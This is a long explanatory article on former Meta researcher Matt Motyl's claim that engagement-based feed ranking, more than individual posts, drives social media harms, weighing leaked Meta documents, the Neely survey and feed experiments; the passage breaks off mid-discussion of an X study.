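# Matt Motyl's argument that engagement-driven design, not content alone, causes platform harms

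## Who is Matt Motyl, and what does he claim?

Matt Motyl is a social psychologist who studies political conflict and how social media affects it. From 2019 to 2023 he worked at Meta, where he ran experiments on how Facebook and Instagram choose which posts people see first. He argues that much of the harm on social media happens because platforms choose whichever posts keep users reacting, and that changing this system does more good than looking for bad posts one at a time.

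Motyl's argument is about how platforms rank posts, including the ones nobody would want removed. Most public argument about social media is about which posts a company should take down, who gets to decide, and whether taking them down amounts to censorship. A company could settle all these disputes and still run a feed that puts the angriest permitted post at the top.

### Career

Motyl earned a doctorate at the University of Virginia in 2014 and became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago. A conference biography from that period, *Matt Motyl*, describes his research as being on the difficulty of talking with people who hold different moral, political or religious views. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta recruited him to Civic Integrity, the team that dealt with threats to elections. He later moved to the company's Social Responsibility unit. According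 to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's short biography, *Matt Motyl*, he worked there on COVID-19 research that Meta shared with the White House Coronavirus Task Force.

Published accounts disagree about when Motyl started at Meta. A March 2026 BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline, says in one place that he was a senior researcher there from 2021 and in another that he worked there from 2019 to 2023. The 2019 date is correct. In *The Research Team Goes to Brussels*, Motyl says he spent four years working in social media, and the biography printed with that post says he left Meta in 2023. He also helped prepare for an election in 2020, which rules out a 2021 start. The 2021 date probably comes from the year Facebook renamed itself Meta.

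Motyl told the BBC that his experiments sometimes covered hundreds of millions of people, who often had "no idea" that they were taking part. Running experiments gave him little say over the product. The Integrity Institute's *The Rise of Political Violence in the Social Media Era* is a first-person essay that Motyl almost certainly wrote, since its details match his career. The essay says that the Civic Integrity team could recommend demoting or removing a post, but that people far above the team made the decision and too often left harmful posts up. During the pandemic, a small team was briefly able to change the ranking of health misinformation. A data-centre technician who objected leaked the team's reports and staff profiles to the activist group Project Veritas. Anti-vaccine extremists began to stalk the team's members, and Meta gave the members security details. Motyl therefore has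 both inside knowledge of the dispute and a personal history in it.

Since leaving, he has been a resident fellow at the Integrity Institute, a think tank that works on online platform safety, and a senior advisor to the University of Southern California's Neely Center. There he analyses the Neely Social Media Index, a repeated national survey of US adults about their good and bad experiences on each platform.

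### The terms of the argument

*Engagement* is any measurable action a user takes on a post, such as liking, commenting, sharing, clicking or continuing to watch. A neighbour who comments "this is a disgrace" on a post about a parking scheme has engaged with it as much as one who comments "thank you".

*Engagement-based ranking* orders a feed by how likely each post is to draw such a response, as predicted from past behaviour. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, describes this as the main way in which internet platforms rank. In a simple version, the system estimates the chance of each kind of response from one particular user, multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

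score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

A recipe and a furious complaint about the school board are competing for the top of one person's feed. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the system predicts a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment on the recipe, against 10% and 12% for the complaint. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, the recipe scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30 and the complaint scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.12 = 0.70, so the complaint goes first. If only likes count, the recipe goes first, by 0.20 to 0.10. *Amplification* means showing a kind of post more often than a stated baseline would, usually a feed in time order.

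*Design* covers the ranking system, interface features, defaults and limits that apply to all posts whatever they say. Choosing how much weight comments get in ranking is a design decision, and it doesn't require reading any post. A more familiar example is autoplay, the default that starts the next video before the viewer asks for it. *Content moderation* means judging individual posts or accounts against rules and then removing, labelling or restricting them, as when a reviewer takes down a post that threatens a named teacher.

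*Borderline content* is legal and mostly within the rules, but the company regards it as harmful. A typical example is a video hinting that a school shooting was staged. Users also object to many things that moderators could not sensibly act on. When the Neely Center asked Twitter users what they had seen that was bad for the world, the answers included "constant arguing between people" and trolling about body image. *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, published in the centre's newsletter, says that most of what they described probably broke no rule and that companies should not police most of it.

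*Integrity work* is what company teams do to try to reduce their product's harm to users and society. In *We Worked On Election Integrity At Meta*, Motyl and Allen (2024) say their part of this work was finding accounts that might interfere with elections, such as those of Russia's Internet Research Agency.

Some integrity work involves both design and moderation. The pandemic team built a way to identify health misinformation, then lowered its weight in the ranking. Changing the ranking sounds like design, but the team targeted posts for what they said, which is moderation by the definition above. This overlap matters when comparing how well the two approaches work.

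### Three claims

Motyl's position contains three claims, and each could be true while the others were false.

1. Ranking for engagement amplifies divisive, harmful and low-quality posts.
2. Company incentives keep it that way.
3. Design changes reduce harm more than moderation does.

Motyl and Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute who also worked at Meta, put the amplification claim most plainly when they write that engagement-based ranking is a problem because people are "disproportionately likely to engage with more harmful content". That statement is about how people behave. Showing amplification also requires evidence that the ranking system turns the extra reactions into extra views, which a comparison with a time-ordered feed can test. Whether those views make anyone angrier, worse informed or more violent is a separate question that needs evidence about people as well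 as feeds.

Motyl's claim about incentives starts with advertising. He told the BBC that the longer platforms hold people's attention, "the more ads they sell". The Berkman Klein Center's *Better Feeds* (2025), a notice of a report that Motyl co-signed, quotes the report as saying that maximising clicks, likes and shares "aligns well with the business interests of tech platforms monetized through advertising". Motyl also told the BBC that safety staff at the company needed agreement from the teams in charge of Reels, Instagram's short-video product, before they could launch a protection there. He said those teams had a reason to refuse, "because toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic".

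Motyl's own evidence complicates claim 2. In *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (2024), he and Glenn Ellingson, another former Meta employee, report experiments in which Meta researchers withheld algorithmic protections against harmful content from some users for at least two years. Many of those users gradually became less active or quit, while the users with the strongest protections engaged more over time. If that is right, amplifying harmful posts hurts the business in the long run, and the incentive in claim 2 has to be a short-term one. Motyl and Ellingson likewise say that the company often resists protections that reduce engagement in the short term. Cunningham reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay longer than users with chronological ones, so the experiments don't imply that a chronological feed would be good for business. The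 two findings are compatible because a feed can rank posts by predicted engagement and still limit the reach of harmful ones.

Meta rejects the accusation. "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," it told the BBC. But claim 2 doesn't require the amplification to be deliberate, only that managers know about the effect and turn down the fixes. Motyl sometimes goes further, as when he and Allen write that Meta ignored internal warnings and "chose instead to seek engagement and profits". They add that the company also acted partly out of fear of angering the political right.

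Claim 3 is the hardest to attribute to Motyl in its full strength. He plainly believes that redesign helps. His main example with Allen is the "break glass" measures, emergency changes that Facebook made around the 2020 election, which they think probably helped to protect it. But by their own account, Facebook both showed users credible news sources in place of "engagement-driven disinformation" and aggressively policed election lies and threats, so the episode cannot show whether the change in ranking or the heavier moderation was responsible. Motyl also doesn't write like an opponent of moderation. His article with Ellingson protests the dismissal of trust and safety staff, the employees who deal with abuse and harmful posts, and blames those cuts for what users went through in 2023.

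### What "not content alone" concedes

Motyl accepts that platform harms also depend on the people who write harmful posts. A ranking system can show a million people a lie about polling stations that someone else made up. He and Allen name foreign propagandists and unverified accounts as causes alongside the algorithm. The essay on political violence gives a broader list of causes: animosity, hostile partisan media, inflammatory rhetoric from elites, political segregation and "poorly moderated social media", which refers to moderation rather than ranking.

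A small piece of arithmetic shows what is left of the argument after the concession:

views of harmful posts = number of harmful posts × average views of each

Removing harmful posts reduces their number, while changing the ranking alters how many views each one gets on average. If that average is high because the system favours such posts, changing the system affects all of them at once, including those no moderator has found and borderline ones no rule forbids. Ranking also affects how many of these posts are written, since people who want an audience learn what it rewards and write more of it. The concession therefore weakens Motyl's argument less than it might seem to. It does rule out the stronger claim that a well-designed platform would need no moderators, because a direct threat or an image of child abuse does harm even at ten views.

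### Who wrote what

Motyl's colleague Ravi Iyer makes a similar argument, often in sharper words, and the two are easy to confuse. Both are psychologists who worked on civic integrity at Meta and later with the Neely Center, and they founded a non-profit with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt to help community groups step in before people radicalise. The well-known line that moderation was "a band-aid rather than a long-term solution" is Iyer's, from *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*.

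Motyl and Iyer differ in substance as well as style, as their reactions to the same event show. In January 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and cut back moderation. Motyl ran a piece in his personal newsletter, *Unmoderated Insights*, under a subtitle saying that Meta "trashes fact-checking, content moderation, and user safety". In an essay that month, *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, Iyer argued that fact-checking had never been large enough to matter much and that the changes to the algorithm deserved the attention. Iyer does accept that some individual posts are harmful and should be removed.

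Motyl alone writes *Unmoderated Insights*, whose posts from June 2024 to February 2025 cover elections, layoffs, teenage safety and political violence. He also wrote nearly all the survey reports in the Neely Center's newsletter, *Designing Tomorrow*, a few of them with co-authors other than Iyer. His articles with Allen and with Ellingson are joint work. The policy text that lists both Motyl and Iyer as authors is *Better Feeds: Algorithms That Put People First*, a set of ranking proposals that the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in March 2025. It has 16 authors, including Allen, so its claims cannot be attributed to Motyl or Iyer individually.

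The strongest version of claim 3 thus comes mostly from Iyer and from the Integrity Institute as an organization. The Institute's *Focus on Features*, a guide for product managers and lawmakers, says that digital harms "largely arise from platform design" and treats moderation as an expensive way to clean up afterwards. Motyl's affiliation makes it likely that he agrees with much of this, but it isn't enough to attribute the guide's statements to him.

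### How sure he is

Motyl's confidence depends a good deal on where he is writing. In the opinion pages, he writes that platforms could make elections safer and "just choose not to". The essay on political violence says that work on misinformation during the pandemic "literally saved lives", but it doesn't estimate how many or explain how anyone would know.

In April 2024, after a year of news coverage about the dangers of social media, Motyl's survey report *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* found that the share of US adults with a recent negative experience on at least one platform had fallen from about one in three to just over one in four. He suggested that the coverage might not reflect the average user, and noted that the claim of special risk to teenage girls was "under dispute". A year later, his *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years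 Since Launching the Social Media Index* again found more improvements than declines. Motyl wrote that "we cannot isolate the specific cause(s)", though he thought pressure from advertisers, courts and regulators had contributed.

There is some of the same wariness in the newsletter. The subtitle of an October 2024 post on teenage safety questions whether the data support "the extreme claims that social media is worse than heroin". An August 2024 post is about whether political violence in the United States is increasing and, if so, what part social media plays. In the essay on political violence, which probably dates from a few weeks earlier, the increase is treated as established. Threats against members of Congress rose tenfold between 2016 and 2021, and by 2023 the country ranked eighth of 179 for the use of social media to organise offline violence. That ranking is weaker support for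 claim 1 than it looks, because it measures organising, and people can organise a riot in a Telegram channel, where messages appear in the order they were sent.

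## How does ranking for engagement spread harm, according to Motyl and Meta's own documents?

A feed can favour harmful posts without anyone at the company choosing them. The ranking system predicts how people will respond to posts, and people respond a lot to posts that anger them. Meta publishes an outline of how its ranking works, and many of the details are in internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, combined the two sources in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

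### How a post reaches the top of the feed

The system starts by collecting candidate posts. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018), which presents the company's account, explains that candidates for Facebook's main feed come from friends, groups and followed pages. The Video tab also draws on creators the user doesn't follow, and a lightweight model first cuts the supply there to about 1,000 videos, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*. Few people get to the end of what is left. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so ranking a post low often means users never see it.

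For each candidate post, a model then estimates how likely the user is to respond in each way, based on how similar users responded to similar posts. Narayanan notes that these estimates are poor for any one person, since people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. But across millions of people, the estimates are good enough to identify posts that will get a large reaction.

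The system combines these estimates into a score, using weights that engineers set. Facebook also adjusted the score for how close the user was to the person posting. The posts with the highest scores go to the top, after some adjustments to stop one account from filling the screen.

In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around a measure it called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a share without text five, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. These values come from *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked documents.

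The weights and predictions in this example are invented. A like counts for 1 point, a comment for 15 and a share for 30, and the platform is ranking two posts about the same new bus timetable to decide which goes at the top of one person's feed.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55 |
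| Outraged | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 + 0.75 + 0.90 = 1.71 |

The outraged post scores three times as high, though fewer people would like it. Almost all of its score comes from comments and shares.

Changing a single weight may not help. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a share to 1.5 after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. At that weight, the two posts score 0.265 and 0.855, and the outraged post's proportional lead grows slightly because comments still count for 15. Narayanan suspects something similar happened on Facebook, where the weight for comments stayed high. If comments and shares had equal weights in this example, the calm post would rank higher only if each counted for less than two-thirds of a like.

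The example assumes that outrage draws comments and shares. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, provided some evidence for this in 2018 with a chart showing that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of what the rules allow. The Integrity Institute's *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* uses the chart to explain the problem.

What users do with the posts they see becomes data for the next predictions. Someone who comments only to correct a false claim about the timetable raises their predicted chance of commenting on similar posts, so the system shows them more. *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design* (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026), a guide for judges, says the system also treats pauses and rewatches as preferences, even when they are incidental. Small differences between posts grow in this loop. According to Narayanan, a post that is 10% more engaging than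 another could get a hundred times the reach.

### What creators learn

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to a Facebook official that MSI was rewarding the most divisive things his company made. According to Hagey and Horwitz, his example was a list of things white people are "guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for it, while articles about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to object, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year.

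Political parties gave Facebook's researchers much the same account. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80%. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The parties had a motive to blame the algorithm for their own choices, so their explanations deserve some suspicion. Still, researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the parties were talking to the company, not to the press. If the parties were right, ranking increases the number of hostile posts as well as the views each one gets.

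### The documents Motyl gave the BBC

Motyl added to this record in March 2026 through the BBC documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*. He gave the BBC dozens of what he called "high-level research documents". The BBC's article about the film, which MyJoyOnline reprinted, quotes several of them.

One internal study concerns sensitive posts, which can include posts that touch on people's moral beliefs or incite violence. These draw more reactions than other posts, especially when they outrage people. As a result, according to the study, Facebook's algorithms "presume that users like that content and want more of it".

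The study describes the mistake of treating engagement as a sign that people want to see more of something. A person can comment on a post because it is infuriating and wish never to have seen it, but the model still records a comment. Internal research from before Motyl's document, which CBS News had reported, also found that engaging with a post "doesn't necessarily mean that a user actually wants to see more" of it. In the summer after the MSI change, Facebook's surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, even though the change had slowed the fall in comments.

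Another study, on creators' financial incentives, says that the engagement-based algorithm "tends to reward negativity". Some publishers will do the right thing anyway, it says, but others will maximise profit at the expense of their audience's wellbeing. It warns that the company could "keep feeding users fast-food", but "that only works for so long".

This is the same complaint Peretti made, but from inside the company. The published passages are good evidence that people at Meta believed in the mechanism, which matters for the claim about incentives because managers can only ignore a warning they have received. The passages contain no measurements, so they are weaker evidence that the mechanism has a large effect.

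Facebook's tests of a ranking change support Motyl's argument more directly than the evidence above, because the company altered how posts spread without having to find and remove the false ones. One part of the ranking formula, *downstream MSI*, raised a post if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of shares. Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped reduce the spread of false content in early tests, and that Facebook made the change in spring 2020. They don't say how much the spread fell.

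### Hostile comments on Reels

One of Motyl's documents compares comments on Reels, Instagram's short videos, with comments on posts in the main Instagram feed. It measures *prevalence*, the share of comments that fall into a harmful category. According to the BBC article, the prevalence of bullying and harassment was 75% higher on Reels. For hate speech the difference was 19%, and for violence and incitement it was 7%.

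The first figure means that bullying comments were 75% more prevalent on Reels than on the main feed. It doesn't measure engagement with Reels that contain bullying, as readers sometimes assume. For example, if 4 in every 1,000 comments on the main feed were bullying, the rate on Reels would be 7 in 1,000. These rates are invented because the article gives only relative differences, and a 75% increase can be large or small in absolute terms.

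Motyl offers the comparison as evidence that Meta launched Reels in 2020 without sufficient safeguards, and it is consistent with that claim. But it is weak evidence about ranking, because nobody randomly assigned people or posts to the two products. The Reels audience may have been younger or otherwise different. A stranger's video may attract ruder comments than a friend's photograph. Moderation may also have caught less on the newer product.

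Some of these differences are still design choices. Meta chose to fill Reels with videos from strangers to compete with TikTok, and if people are ruder to strangers, that choice contributed to the bullying regardless of the ranking weights. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to show similar users the same videos in different orders and count the hostile comments.

The document also describes the comments as "violating", meaning they broke Meta's rules and moderators were already supposed to remove them. Someone who thinks Instagram mainly needed more moderators could therefore cite the same figures.

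### Incentives inside Meta

Motyl blames the missing safeguards on a "power imbalance" in which Reels teams could veto safety staff's proposals. Cunningham notes that individual teams at platforms often have targets for raising short-run engagement, which helps to explain how such an arrangement would work. Suppose a safety team proposes a filter that hides probable abuse, and a test finds 10% fewer abusive comments but also 1% fewer comments overall. A Reels team with a target for comments could veto the filter because of the overall drop, even if nobody is in favour of abuse.

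Motyl was among the people making these requests, and Reels managers may have had objections that he gave little weight, such as that filters would hide harmless jokes.

The leaked documents show one refusal by Zuckerberg in detail. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive posts, asked him to extend the reduction in downstream MSI beyond civic and health posts. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Narayanan describes a similar choice from early 2021. Facebook had surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to push such posts down the feed. The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker one.

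The BBC's staffing figures come from another former employee, not from Motyl. Meta invested in 700 staff for Reels while refusing safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people for election integrity. Brandon Silverman, whose monitoring tool CrowdTangle Facebook had bought, gave the BBC the figure of 700 and said safety teams struggled to hire even small numbers. This comparison leaves out the safety staff Meta already had, which Facebook put at over 40,000 people in a statement quoted by Fortune (2021). Motyl's complaint could still hold with a workforce that large if its members need another team's permission to change the product.

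Two more former employees go further than Motyl does. An engineer whom the BBC article calls Tim said that his team had been reducing borderline content until Meta began losing to TikTok, when a senior vice-president ended the limits on posts that users were engaging with. This is the most direct allegation of a deliberate choice, but it rests on one anonymous person. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified at a trial of Meta in Oakland in August 2026 that the company consistently put profits before safety and tied pay to keeping children online (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). If so, the incentive to increase engagement applied to individual employees as well as teams.

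The MSI change reduced the time people spent on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had said it would, so Motyl's explanation that more time on the platform means more advertising is a little too simple. Facebook accepted the loss because comments and original posts had been declining and staff feared that users would eventually leave. In tests, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The company was trying to keep people coming back, which can matter more to an advertising business than how long each visit lasts.

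It is less clear whether harmful posts cost Meta money in the end. The "fast-food" study implies that they will, as do Motyl and Ellingson's reported experiments, in which users without protections drifted away. Jeff Horwitz, co-author of the 2021 Journal report, disagrees. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he cites an internal memo about users who distrusted the company but kept logging in. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company's overall growth can mask the loss of some users in an experiment. But if advertising revenue never suffers, managers have little reason to correct the problem even in the long run.

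### Meta's denial, and what the documents can prove

Meta denies that it amplifies harmful posts on purpose. It told the BBC that it has strict policies to protect users, has invested significantly in safety over the last decade, and has introduced Teen Accounts with built-in protections. Its public explanation of ranking also says that it removes posts it predicts to be objectionable or ranks them lower. A post that scores 1.71 under the formula can therefore still end up far down the feed if Meta's systems identify it as harmful.

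The denial is a better answer to some of Motyl's allies than to Motyl. In *Do not prioritize profit over the health of TikTok and Instagram users* (2026), a response to the documentary, the campaign group Bits of Freedom accuses both companies of "deliberately" prioritising extreme content. The study about outrage doesn't support the claim that this was deliberate, since it describes a system that wrongly treats reactions as preferences. Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation system, told the BBC that to its engineers "all the content is just an ID".

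Facebook's executives have conceded much of the mechanism. In 2021 Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that any algorithm risks promoting objectionable posts. Facebook had just begun giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and he said the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for such subjects. A company spokesman, Andy Stone, rejected the much larger claim that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions", noting that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Motyl can accept that, since he also lists causes outside the platforms.

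The selection of the documents is a more serious problem. Motyl chose what to give the BBC, the BBC chose what to quote, and most of the material remains private. Integrity researchers' job is also to look for harm, so even their complete files would contain little about what ranking does well. Haugen's larger leak is more varied. Gizmodo, which published many of the leaked documents, lists one called "Is Ranking Good?" and summarizes its answer as "sometimes, for some people".

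The evidence is also old. Motyl left Meta in 2023, and Narayanan found few documents in Haugen's collection from after mid-2020, so the current weights may be quite different. The agreement between the two leaks makes it unlikely that Motyl picked out a few unusual memos. But that agreement doesn't establish how much harmful material engagement-based ranking adds to a feed, which outside researchers have tried to measure by comparing ranked feeds with time-ordered ones.

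## Do surveys and independent experiments bear him out?

Motyl's main evidence from outside Meta is the Neely Social Media Index, which surveys a nationally representative panel about 16 services, including email and text messaging. He has reported six waves, from March 2023 to January 2025. Panel members say whether they saw anything they would consider "bad for the world" in the past 28 days on each service they use. The question includes misleading, hateful and unnecessarily divisive content as examples. Other questions cover experiences that affected them personally, meaningful connections with other people, and learning something useful.

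In the January 2025 results, 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users had seen something bad for the world, the two highest rates in the survey. Discord and Pinterest had the lowest rates, and those for FaceTime, LinkedIn, Snapchat and WhatsApp were only slightly higher. In *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, Motyl found no significant change in this rate on any platform over the whole period.

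These results fit his argument, since X and Facebook choose which posts people see and a video call doesn't. But the survey can't separate the effects of a platform's design from those of who uses it and why. As with the Reels figures, nobody assigned people at random. Someone who opens X to follow an election will see more angry politics than someone who opens Pinterest to plan a kitchen, whatever order the posts come in. Pinterest also uses an algorithm to choose what people see, so a ranked feed can't fully explain the difference. And someone who spends three hours a day on Facebook has more chances to see a bad post in four weeks than someone who makes two video calls.

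Comparing a platform with its own past avoids some of these problems. In *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, Motyl reported that the share of users with a bad personal experience had fallen by 37% on Nextdoor, 36% on Reddit, 34% on TikTok and 21% on Facebook. He wrote that the falls were mainly on a couple of platforms that had launched "major product initiatives regarding content moderation and political content". This explanation fits poorly with his view that redesign does more than moderation. Showing people less politics changes the ranking, but it targets posts by subject, so it is partly moderation, like the pandemic team's work. Much of the improvement had also faded by January 2025, when only Nextdoor's rate was still significantly lower than in March 2023.

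Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, complicates the thesis in another way. In 2023 its users reported bad personal experiences at as high a rate as users of X and Facebook. Motyl read their responses and found that they were mainly upset at learning about crimes near their homes, not about anything specific to the platform. Such news is unpleasant however the feed is ordered. Researchers at Yale's Justice Collaboratory found that these conversations still had value for people thinking about how to stay safe. A bad experience reported in the survey is therefore not always a harm, or something that better design would prevent.

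The last of these waves closed on 4 January 2025, just before Meta announced its cuts to fact-checking and moderation, so it can't show what those cuts did.

### Does ranking amplify hostile posts?

A better test compares two feeds for the same person. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order.

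The tweets Twitter picked expressed more anger than the time-ordered tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the ratings typically vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. But anger was already common without the ranking. In the time-ordered feed, which came from accounts people had chosen to follow, 52% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 62% of those Twitter picked.

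Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but they wanted to see its political tweets 0.18 SD less than those in the time-ordered feed. This supports the complaint in Motyl's leaked documents that the system treats reactions as if they were preferences.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. It may also understate the effect of ranking, because people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and writers learn what it rewards. A time-ordered feed therefore already reflects some of the algorithm's influence.

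Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap in autumn 2024. They compared the personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking amplified were slightly negatively correlated with the users' own (−0.15).

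Replies may explain this. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values well, but the posts they replied to matched less well, presumably because people also reply to argue. Replies made up under 7% of the recorded engagement, yet X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation experimentally, and in a repeat of the study the mismatch appeared for Democrats but not for Republicans.

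Evidence from Facebook is more mixed. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave a random sample of consenting users time-ordered feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported that these users saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, by Prithvi Iyer (2023; not Motyl's colleague Ravi Iyer), says that time order cut uncivil content by almost half and raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Facebook's ranking was therefore amplifying uncivil content while limiting content from untrustworthy sources, so claim 1 held only for uncivil content.

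The comparison between time-ordered and ranked feeds is flawed, however, because Meta had temporarily cleaned up the ranked one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed during the experiment, which the published study didn't report. These were the "break glass" measures that Motyl and Allen praise. In the months after the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%.

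A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes don't account for the whole difference. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the time-ordered feed, a ranked feed of the same length had about 59. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole experiment, that feed would have had about 78 without them, still fewer than 100. The two studies define untrustworthy sources differently, so the true figure could be quite different. Either way, Bagchi and colleagues' results support Motyl's broader view that a company can change what people see by changing how it ranks.

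A time-ordered feed may also be a poor baseline. Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, note that such a feed on Facebook mixes friends' posts with those from every group a user has joined, and doesn't limit posts from people who post constantly. A feed of friends' original posts would probably look very different.

Kalra (2025) instead used a random feed as the baseline, in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Random selection reduced exposure to toxic posts by 27% and use of the platform by 35%, so part of the drop in exposure may reflect people watching less. Users with random feeds also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts, which suggests that people still want such material when the algorithm stops selecting it for them.

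### What happens when toxic posts disappear?

If hostile posts keep people on a platform, hiding them should reduce use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this on 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. For six weeks in 2022, a browser extension hid posts and comments for a randomly chosen group of these users if software predicted that at least three in ten people would call them toxic. One of the researchers later gave the threshold as two in ten in a summary for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication.

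The extension hid 7% of what the group would have seen. An index combining several kinds of engagement fell by only a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations. But time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and users saw 27% fewer Facebook adverts. They spent more time on other sites such as Reddit. In a companion survey, people who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments.

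These results are good evidence for Motyl's claim about incentives, because a manager who hides toxic posts would see time spent and advertising fall within weeks. They are harder to reconcile with the internal Meta experiments that he and Ellingson describe. Six weeks may be too short to see users gradually leave, as they did in those experiments, but a manager with a quarterly target may not be willing to wait much longer.

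The experiment does not support the idea that design works better than moderation. The extension hid posts based on their content, much as a moderator would, and it also affected what users wrote. Posts and comments by users in the treated group were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD and made people lonelier, while hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suggest that some hostile posts come from friends and political allies, so hiding them cuts people off from what their own circle is talking about. This is only one experiment, and it measured the effect on people who read toxic posts,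 not on the people those posts attack. Still, it gives moderators and ranking reformers reason not to assume that every view of a hostile post harms the viewer.

### Does amplification change people?

Ranking may not make people more hostile, even if it shows them angrier posts. Researchers often measure this hostility as *affective polarization*, which is dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side.

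In the 2020 election studies, three months of time-ordered feeds didn't significantly change affective polarization, opinions on issues or political knowledge. Prithvi Iyer's summary describes two other experiments. One removed all reshared posts, which cut exposure to untrustworthy news by more than half, and the other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither detectably changed polarization.

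Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who wrote that changes to the feeds "did not reduce polarization". Wagner also thought Meta had set the research agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence, though he called the studies rigorous.

Ravi Iyer and Schroeder argue that such experiments couldn't have detected the effect critics worry about. Attitudes to political opponents are stable, and changing one source of information for three months rarely changes them. The experiments altered individuals' feeds, but their friends, newspapers and politicians were still subject to the old algorithm. If a party writes harsher posts because Facebook rewards them, as the Polish party's staff said, giving one voter a time-ordered feed won't change what the party posts. The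 studies also measured average effects, which could hide changes among people who were already extreme.

These objections are reasonable, but they also mean that no experiment researchers can practically run could count against the claim. A stronger reply would show an effect that the 2020 design missed, and a study of X comes close. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues worked without the company's help. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the time-ordered feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the time-ordered feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

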